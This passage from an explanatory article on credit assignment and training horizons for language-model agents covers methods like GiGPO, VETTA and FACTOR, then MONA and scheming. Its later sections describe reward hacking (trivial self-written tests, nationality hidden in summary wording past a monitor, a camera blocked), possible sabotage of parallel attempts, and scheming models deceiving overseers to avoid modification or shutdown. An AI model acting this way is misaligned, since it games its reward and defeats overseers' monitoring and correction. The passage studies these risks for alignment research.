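| Click the right item | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.33 |
| Click the wrong item | 0.86 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.60 | −0.67 |

Only the discount distinguishes the right click from the wrong one. Even with the discount, the wrong click has a positive advantage, because the agent recovered from it. The average used as the baseline also depends on the actions it is used to judge, because an attempt that returns to a page five times contributes five results to that average.

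The team trained Qwen2.5 models with eight attempts per task on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated store with 1.1 million products. With $F = 1$, the 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 86.1% of ALFWorld tasks (72.8% under GRPO) and 67.4% of WebShop tasks (56.8% under GRPO), averaged over three runs. Removing either part of the advantage lowered the success rate. The extra calculations added about half a second to each six-minute iteration.

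In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the state groups contained at least two visits throughout training. Early on, many groups were large because agents got stuck in loops. By iteration 140, most contained six to eight visits, which suggests that all eight attempts were following much the same route. Comparing them then provides little training signal, because the comparison depends on attempts taking different actions from the same state.

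Repeated states are rarer in realistic workspaces. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (Su and Wen, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to use a command line, where nearly every observation can be unique. GiGPO scored below GSPO, which uses one advantage for the whole attempt, in seven of nine comparisons. Su and Wen propose grouping actions by the structure of their shell commands instead of requiring identical states. One part of their advantage takes the average result of attempts that had a similar history and then ran a similar command, and subtracts the average result of all attempts with a similar history. The full method beat GSPO in eight of the nine comparisons, although episodes were limited to six steps.

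### One value for each turn

A critic can estimate a turn's value without repeated states. Chen and colleagues' Turn-PPO treats each completion as one action and predicts the value once per turn. GAE then works as before, with turns in place of tokens, so a given $\lambda$ carries the final reward back over many more tokens. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the first of 50 turns gets 8% of its estimate directly from the final reward, while the first of thousands of tokens would get practically none. However, every token in a completion gets the same credit.

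Turn-level values did well in Chen and colleagues' tests. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with a reward only for solving it, Turn-PPO solved 78.1% of boards, compared with 63.8% for GiGPO, 35.4% for PPO with token values linked across turns, and 28.7% for GRPO. On ScienceWorld, Turn-PPO succeeded 50.7% of the time and the other three between 38% and 41%. The gap between the two PPO versions isn't entirely due to the critic, because Turn-PPO also clips the probability ratio for a whole completion instead of for each token.

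### First the turn, then its tokens

VETTA predicts values at both levels. Its critic has one output for the turn and another for each token. The token advantages would also shift the average credit for the completion, so the method subtracts their mean $\bar A^{\text{tok}}_k$ before adding them to the turn's advantage:

$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\big(A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j} - \bar A^{\text{tok}}_k\big).$$

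Chen and colleagues set $\gamma = \lambda = 1$ for tokens and 0.95 for turns. Every token in a completion then has the same return, which cancels when the mean is subtracted. Each token's correction is therefore the critic's average prediction over the completion minus its prediction just before that token. If the predictions before four tokens are 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, the corrections are +0.2, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.2. The second token caused the rise in the prediction, but the first gets the same bonus. The token-level credit thus depends entirely on the critic and locates the important decision only roughly.

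VETTA beat Turn-PPO on all four benchmarks, though by only 1.2 points on ALFWorld with the 7-billion-parameter model (95.5% to 94.3%) and 1.5 points on ScienceWorld. With the smaller model, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 3 increased success on WebShop from 59.7% to 73.8% but reduced it on ALFWorld from 91.9% to 79.8%. The team used different values of $\alpha$ for different benchmarks, and at $\alpha = 1$ VETTA would have trailed GiGPO on WebShop. The error bars cover repeated tests of one trained model, not repeated training runs.

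More surprisingly, success rates were higher when the team kept only the first two of the critic's 28 transformer blocks than when they used the full critic. The smaller critic also cut the time spent on the critic by about 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop. If this holds on harder tasks, the compute needed for a second large network would be a much weaker objection to using critics for agents.

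Ma and colleagues also separate the two levels, but start from GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt. Their method, FACTOR, divides it among the turns. With no discount, a turn's credit is

$$A^\star_k = r_k + \tilde V(H_{k+1}) - \tilde V(H_k),$$

where $\tilde V$ equals the baseline $b$ at the start of the task and 0 after the end. The intermediate values cancel, so the credits always add up to $R - b$. For example, take a successful attempt with a baseline of 0.5. If the estimated chance of success is 0.7 after the first turn and 0.3 after the second, the three turns get +0.2, −0.4 and +0.7, which sum to 0.5. GRPO would give each turn 0.5.

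Ma and colleagues call this credit-conserving, but the credits would add up correctly even if the intermediate values were random, so the property is not evidence that the values are good. The team trains the value estimates on extra continuations, four from each of two restored points in an episode. The resulting credits had the same sign as a more thorough sampled estimate 84.2% of the time. By comparison, Wang and colleagues found that PPO's critic did little better than chance at predicting the direction of change within maths answers, although a whole turn is easier to judge than a short stretch of reasoning.

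FACTOR then spreads each turn's credit over the tokens of its action:

$$C_{k,j} = \omega_{k,j} A^\star_k, \qquad \omega_{k,j} \ge 0, \qquad \frac{1}{L_k}\sum_j \omega_{k,j} = 1,$$

where $L_k$ now counts only the action's tokens. To set the weights, a frozen copy of the model computes the tokens' probabilities again with the next observation added to its context. In an action with positive credit, tokens that become more likely with this hindsight get more weight. In one with negative credit, tokens that become less likely do. Reasoning tokens outside the action keep the advantage for the whole attempt.

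The loss also averages over each action's tokens before averaging over actions, so that long actions don't count more than short ones. Ma and colleagues present this as removing a length bias, but it departs from the exact policy gradient, as GRPO's division by answer length does. Averaging this way raised FACTOR's success rate on ScienceWorld from 45.1% to 48.9%.

With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, success rates rose from GRPO to each new method as follows, in per cent:

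| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 77.6 → 90.2 | 66.1 → 75.2 | 38.1 → 40.2 |
| VETTA | 77.6 → 95.5 | 66.1 → 76.0 | 38.1 → 52.2 |
| FACTOR | 75.4 → 92.0 | 64.3 → 82.4 | 35.5 → 48.9 |

The rows come from different test conditions. For example, VETTA's ALFWorld tasks came from a split that resembles the training tasks, while FACTOR's came from the unseen split. Much of FACTOR's gain over GRPO also comes from SERL, an earlier method it builds on, which already uses hindsight to weight tokens. SERL alone scored 89.8%, 80.0% and 44.7%, so FACTOR added between 2 and 4 points. Randomly shuffling the credits among actions lowered the score by 4 points on ScienceWorld but made no difference on WebShop, so precise turn credit evidently matters more for some tasks than for others.

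The update can also weight actions and reasoning differently. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, found that actions made up only about 3% to 15% of agents' tokens, and the rest was reasoning. Their method, ActFocus, gives reasoning tokens less weight and uncertain action tokens more. It improved final success by an average of 17 points over PPO and 35 over GRPO, on models of up to 3 billion parameters. Part of the improvement over GRPO came from avoiding a decline late in training.

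The justification for ActFocus's weighting is a correlation measured on Sokoban. Uncertainty in action tokens correlated with how much rewards varied between attempts (0.54), while uncertainty in reasoning tokens didn't. This doesn't show that reasoning is unimportant, since the reasoning determines which action the model writes. ActFocus may work mainly because it removes noise from many tokens.

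### Discounting by turn

Lambert thinks discounting may return for agents. If it does, the turn is a more natural unit for it than the token. If the goal is only to complete the task, success after 50 turns is as good as success after 10, so the only reasons to discount are that extra turns use time and resources, or that discounting reduces noise in the gradient.

With one final reward, a discount per turn leaves turn $k$ of $K$ with the return $\gamma^{K-k}R$, and all the tokens in a turn share it. Chen and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.95$ per turn in tasks of up to 50 turns. In the longest episodes, the first turn gets $0.95^{49}$, or about 8%, of the final reward:

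| Turns in the episode | Share at the first turn, $\gamma = 0.95$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 49% | 87% | 100% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 100% |

A discount of 0.95 per turn is far milder than the same discount per token. If each turn has 400 tokens, it amounts to about 0.99987 per token. But it can still change which plan is best: a plan that always succeeds but takes 50 turns has a lower expected return at the first turn than one that takes 10 turns and succeeds only 13% of the time.

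Kimi-Researcher used a discount deliberately to shorten searches. In an episode of $T$ steps that ends in a correct answer, step $i$ gets the reward

$$r\,\gamma^{\,T-i}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1 .$$

This is position discounting with steps in place of tokens. If $\gamma$ were 0.95, the first step would get 63% of the reward in a 10-step search and 23% in a 30-step search.

The effect is clearest when the agent could already answer. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being right. If one more search raised this to 96%, searching would be worth $0.95 \times 0.96 = 0.912$, more than the 0.90 from answering at once. If the search raised the chance only to 93%, it would be worth 0.884, and the agent should answer without searching.

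Moonshot AI applies the decay only to correct episodes. If wrong answers earn a negative reward, discounting them too would penalise the early steps of a long failure less than those of a short one. Moonshot AI publishes neither its value of $\gamma$ nor a comparison with undiscounted training, so readers can't tell how much the decay helped. The decay also works against the gains from context management, which came with longer searches.

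There is little evidence for discounting turns. In *ProCredit*, the reduction in turns came with some loss of accuracy. GiGPO needs the discount to distinguish a mistake from its correction within one successful attempt. VETTA's experiments vary the token weight and the critic's design, but not the turn discount. FACTOR made large gains over GRPO without a discount, so trainers can credit individual turns without making later success worth less.

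## What horizon this training gives a model

The word "horizon" has at least three meanings here. An objective's horizon is how far ahead a reward can lie and still count. A learning signal's horizon is how far back from a reward an update can reach the tokens that helped earn it. A trained model's horizon is how far ahead it plans, or how distant an outcome can be and still affect its choices. A discount factor of one and a rule for ending episodes together determine only the objective's horizon.

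The three can differ widely in a single model. With $\gamma = 1$, $\lambda = 0.95$ and a poor critic, PPO's objective covers a whole 10,000-token solution, but its signal may teach the model almost nothing about how to begin one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out in *MONA* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, that models trained to predict only the next token can still write coherent paragraphs.

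METR, which evaluates AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for each model. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the model's ability, not the span of rewards that counted in training or how far ahead the model's goals extend.

### The whole episode and nothing after it

Without a discount, the training horizon is still limited to the episode. A reward counts in full however late in the episode it comes, but any reward that would come after the episode ends doesn't count.

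Suppose an agent spends 40 turns fixing a bug and earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass. A note it writes at turn 3 gets full credit for helping at turn 40. If the fix makes next month's changes harder, the reward is unaffected, so training doesn't discourage it. If the developer extended the episode to include next month's changes, the reward for the tokens in the first 40 turns would also depend on how those changes went.

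*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the term "incentivised episode" for the period in which consequences can causally affect the gradients. Training therefore puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything that happens later. If a training run lasts from January to July, the incentivised episode can't exceed six months, and it is usually far shorter.

A scorer can still take the future into account by predicting it. A labeller who expects messy code to cause trouble may give it a lower score. The model then learns from the labeller's forecast, whether or not the trouble occurs. Carlsmith leaves such forecasts out of his definition but notes that they could train a model to pursue long-term aims within short episodes.

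The design choices discussed so far affect the objective and the signal as follows:

| Choice | Effect on the objective | Effect on the learning signal |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the episode earlier | Later rewards stop counting | Nothing comes back from beyond the new end |
| Lowering $\gamma$ | Delayed rewards count for less | Weaker for delayed rewards |
| Adding rewards for intermediate steps | Changes, unless each episode's total stays the same | Often less noisy |
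| Splitting the same total among tokens, $\gamma = 1$ | None | Can be less noisy |
| Critic or group baseline, $\lambda = 1$ | None | Differs in noise |
| $\lambda < 1$, exact critic | None | Less noisy |
| $\lambda < 1$, wrong critic | None | Biased, and may miss distant effects |

### Does token-level credit make training short-sighted?

Crediting individual tokens can still teach a model to look ahead, because the size of the unit that gets credit doesn't determine which consequences the credit includes. At $\gamma = 1$ with a single final reward, a token's exact advantage is the change it makes to the expected final reward, so it includes every later consequence within the episode. Zhang defines an action's credit as the difference between the result with that action and the result with a reference action, for a stated horizon and a stated way of continuing. The trainer therefore has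 to choose the horizon before measuring credit for a unit of any size.

For example, suppose a model writes tests and then code, and its reward is the share of its own tests that the code passes. Half the time it writes thorough tests, and its code passes 60% of them. Otherwise it writes trivial tests, and its code passes them all. The average reward is 0.8, so the token that begins the trivial tests has an exact advantage of $1 - 0.8 = +0.2$, although the reward arrives only after the model has written the code. A shared advantage also gives that token +0.2. Both methods train the model to cheat, and exact token-level credit would probably do so faster, because it wouldn't also reinforce tokens that made no difference.

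Even setting $\lambda = 0$, which uses only the critic's next prediction, doesn't shorten the horizon if the critic is exact. The critic's prediction rises from 0.8 to 1 as soon as the model begins the trivial tests, because the prediction already reflects how easily the code will pass them.

Now suppose the critic predicts 0.8 throughout, whether the tests are trivial or thorough. At $\lambda = 0$, the choice of tests gets no credit, and the whole +0.2 goes to the last token of the code. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a choice made 1,000 tokens earlier gets almost no credit. At $\lambda = 1$, it gets the full +0.2 again. So token-level credit can make learning short-sighted, but only when the critic is wrong and $\lambda$ is below one.

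Sequence-level credit does not guarantee foresight either. If each reply in a conversation is its own episode, the advantage shared by its tokens never rewards a clarifying question for the better answer that follows. Token-level credit does reward the question for that answer if the episode covers the whole conversation.

### MONA: stopping reward from flowing back

Farquhar and colleagues propose a method that really does shorten the objective's horizon, called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA). They divide a task into steps, each ending with a reward or a response from the environment. For a language model, a step is typically one completion. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA instead aims for

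$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \,\big],$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. This amounts to $\gamma = 0$ between steps. The tokens within a completion can still all share that completion's reward.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model gets a high return through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, such as writing trivial tests and then passing them. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests comes only from the overseer's rating. If the overseer rates trivial and thorough tests equally, training does not push the model towards either.

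MONA's formula looks much like one-step credit from a critic, $r_t + V(s_{t+1})$. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the expected value of the next state under an expert's policy, an ideally trained MONA policy does at least as well as the expert. But a critic learns its estimates from results, so once a trick has worked, the critic raises its predictions for the steps that led to it. MONA's overseer has to judge a step without seeing its results, so a trick the overseer doesn't understand earns no extra approval.

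The team also uses causal diagrams to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. The MONA agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer.

### What the MONA experiments found

The team compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA on three tasks, giving both methods the same rewards:

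| Task | Intended behaviour | Hack that ordinary training learned |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code | Varied, correct tests and code that solves the problem | Correct but trivial tests |
| Summarise a loan application, then decide from the summary | Ignore the applicant's nationality | Hide the nationality in the summary's wording |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Stop after one box | Block the camera, then push in both boxes |

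MONA avoided the hack in all three tasks. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and had two steps each. On the programming task, with ten runs per method, the model given ordinary training earned more reward but wrote worse code, as measured by separate tests it hadn't written.

In the loan data, the right decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model given ordinary training kept those penalties near zero but still made better decisions than it could have without knowing the nationality. One summary described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA-trained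 model's didn't change.

The hidden wording may not have been a response to the monitor. In one experiment, the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, but the ordinary model still encoded nationality indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. The programming task was also artificial, because the team left room for improvement by telling the model in the prompt that it was a bad programmer.

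The camera task is a simple grid world in which the researchers could vary the optimisation horizon directly. The agent behaved as intended with a one-step horizon and perfect approval, but learned to block the camera when the horizon was longer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed this contrast using the original team's published data, with hacking rates of 91.5% under ordinary training and 0.0% under MONA with perfect approval.

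Another experiment on the loan task kept the one-step optimisation but replaced the overseer's rating of each summary with an actual result, the quality of the decision a frozen model made from that summary. The hack came back, with the policy hiding the nationality in the tone of its summaries. Credit for a single step can therefore teach a multi-step strategy if that credit depends on what actually happens next. This bears directly on token-level credit because VinePPO estimates a step's value in a similar way, by having the model continue from it.

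### What MONA costs

A model trained with MONA can miss strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues cite Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later considered it brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have given it low approval. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less measured reward than ordinary training almost by definition, and they don't recommend it for current systems, where developers can usually detect and correct reward hacks.

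It also does not prevent hacks that need only one step. On the programming task, a model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. Developers therefore have to make steps small enough for an overseer to judge, which gets harder as models become more capable.

Good approval may also be hard to obtain. When the team added noise to the approval in the camera task, the agent needed a longer optimisation horizon to perform well. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the best run with a learned overseer showed no hacking, but the agent did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. These were small pilot runs, and the paper attributes the gap to insufficient optimisation. An agent that rarely does anything useful can also have a hacking rate of zero, so that rate has to be read alongside how often the agent does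 what was intended.

One compromise is to count rewards in full for a fixed number of steps and use approval for everything later. But a longer horizon doesn't always help. Farquhar and colleagues construct a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the better medium-term choice leads to a disaster later.

### What reward hacking shows about goals

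These experiments show that training on the total reward can teach a model to take an early step that makes a later reward easier to earn. They don't show what goal, if any, the model is pursuing. A model that writes trivial tests might do so out of habit, to get its code to pass, or to maximise its reward. All three would produce the same behaviour on this task, and none of the experiments offered the model a choice between reward in the current episode and something it might value afterwards.

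The main agent in the camera task learned to block the camera even though it was just a table of values. Multi-step hacking therefore doesn't require understanding training or caring about the distant future. The language-model tasks had only two steps, so they provide little evidence about plans spanning a hundred turns of an agent's work.

Conversely, a short objective doesn't guarantee a short-sighted model. Farquhar and colleagues warn that MONA removes an incentive to hack but can't ensure that the model won't hack, because it might have acquired the tendency in some other way, such as from a "character" that its developers instilled.

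### How effects can leak between episodes

What developers call an episode, which Carlsmith terms the intuitive episode, may not be the span that training rewards. Yang and colleagues, for instance, make the natural choice of defining a language model's episode as one full response, but whether later responses also affect the gradients depends on the details of the training process. In pretraining, the computation at one position also feeds into later predictions, so training rewards the model for preparing for those too, even if someone calls each next-token prediction an episode.

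Carlsmith considers an agent that must choose each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. Each day is an episode. From conversations with researchers, he concludes that at least some algorithms would not reinforce generosity over time, even though generous agents tend to start their days with 10 points. He says he is still confused about the details.

The baseline identity resolves the matter for the plain policy gradient. Suppose yesterday's agent was equally likely to give or take, today's agent can't see which it did, and the baseline is the average reward of 5.5. The advantages are:

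| Today's choice | Yesterday's agent gave 10 | Yesterday's agent gave nothing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 1 point | +5.5 | −4.5 | +0.5 |
| Give 10 points to tomorrow | +4.5 | −5.5 | −0.5 |

Yesterday's gift adds 10 points whatever the agent does today, so it cancels out on average when training compares actions, and training favours taking. This holds for any probability of a gift. If the agent can see whether there was a gift, training compares actions separately in each case.

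Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested a similar game. An agent that cooperated lost half a point immediately and gained one point in the next round. With $\gamma = 0$, agents trained with plain REINFORCE almost always learned to defect, as the identity implies. Other training methods sometimes taught the agent to cooperate with its future self, even with the same discount factor.

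Population-based training runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Learners that had cooperated were more likely to be in a good position at each comparison, so the process tended to copy them. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons produced more cooperation. An outer training loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over several rounds had a similar effect.

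A Q-learning agent, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, cooperated persistently in three of five runs without any outer loop. The agent usually repeated its previous action, so most of its cooperation followed cooperation, with a reward of 0, and most of its defection followed defection, with a reward of −0.5. Its value estimates therefore mixed up the effect of the current action with that of the previous one.

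In the simple games, Krueger and colleagues greatly reduced the leakage by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that any later reward from its actions went to another learner. The method did not work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests drift faster.

GRPO and PPO are closer to plain REINFORCE than to Q-learning, but the identity doesn't apply to them exactly because they use approximations such as clipping. Files or memories that persist between episodes can change later rewards, but they don't by themselves create a leak between episodes, because those rewards don't multiply the gradients of tokens from earlier episodes. Developers add an outer loop when they compare several runs and keep the best one. Carlsmith considers this kind of selection much weaker than gradient descent.

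A group baseline could reward an agent for sabotaging another attempt at the same task. With two agents, the first agent's advantage is $R_1 - R_2$, which rises when the second fails. If they share a workspace, the first could increase its advantage by spoiling the second's work, because $R_2$ would depend on the first agent's actions. This follows from the formula, but none of these experiments tested it. Giving each attempt its own workspace removes the problem.

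### Goals that reach past the episode

Even without any leak, a model might learn goals that extend beyond the episode. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect gold coins within ten minutes. It could learn the goal of getting coins in those ten minutes, or of getting as many coins as possible over all time. If both goals lead to the same behaviour in training, they earn the same reward. He compares this with evolution, which never selected people for the effects of their actions a trillion years later, yet produced some people who care about those effects.

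His main concern is scheming, in which a model that understands its training performs well to gain power later. Such a model would need a goal that extends beyond the episode, and he describes two ways such a goal could arise.

A model could develop a long horizon before that horizon plays any part in scheming. Goals have no time limit by default, and a model that learns the goal of getting a maths problem solved may keep that goal after a five-minute limit has passed. Models may also track time in tokens or clicks, so a limit learned in those units needn't correspond to any particular calendar time.

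Alternatively, gradient descent could favour a long-term goal because it gives the model a reason to score well now. A model whose goal is to have influence next year may try to score well on its current task to avoid being modified.

Developers might also deliberately train for long-term goals. If they reward actions that seem likely to increase a company's profits over many years, the model may learn to pursue those profits. MONA's approval is a similar forecast, so it could in principle produce a model with long-term goals even though each step is optimised separately.

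Carlsmith also gives reasons to doubt that such goals will arise or last. Training penalises them whenever they reduce the reward in the current episode. If the maths model spends its five minutes writing a letter urging future generations to solve the problem, it gets no reward. Developers can create such conflicts on purpose. For example, they can offer the coin collector more coins later in exchange for fewer now, and penalise it for accepting. This works best before the model understands that it is in training, because a scheming model that understands this could turn down the offer to protect its long-term goal.

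Another argument for expecting scheming is that a huge variety of long-term goals would give a model a reason to do well in training, while relatively few goals are intended. Carlsmith takes this seriously but replies that training can select very strongly. Even if there were $2^{100}$ scheming goals for every other goal, 100 updates that each halved the remaining possibilities could overcome the difference. Scheming also requires extra reasoning, which may slow a model down enough for training to select against it.

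In 2023, Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for models that pursue goals and understand their situation. This was a personal judgement based mostly on theoretical arguments. Those arguments barely depend on whether the trainer uses a critic or a group baseline, because that choice doesn't change which consequences fall outside the episode.

Episode length matters more. Carlsmith points out that a model whose goals end with the episode may still deceive its overseers to achieve them, for example if they would shut it down once they knew what it was doing. A short exchange leaves little time for this, but when an episode covers several days of an agent's work, undiscounted training gives full credit to a deception on the first day that increases the reward on the last.
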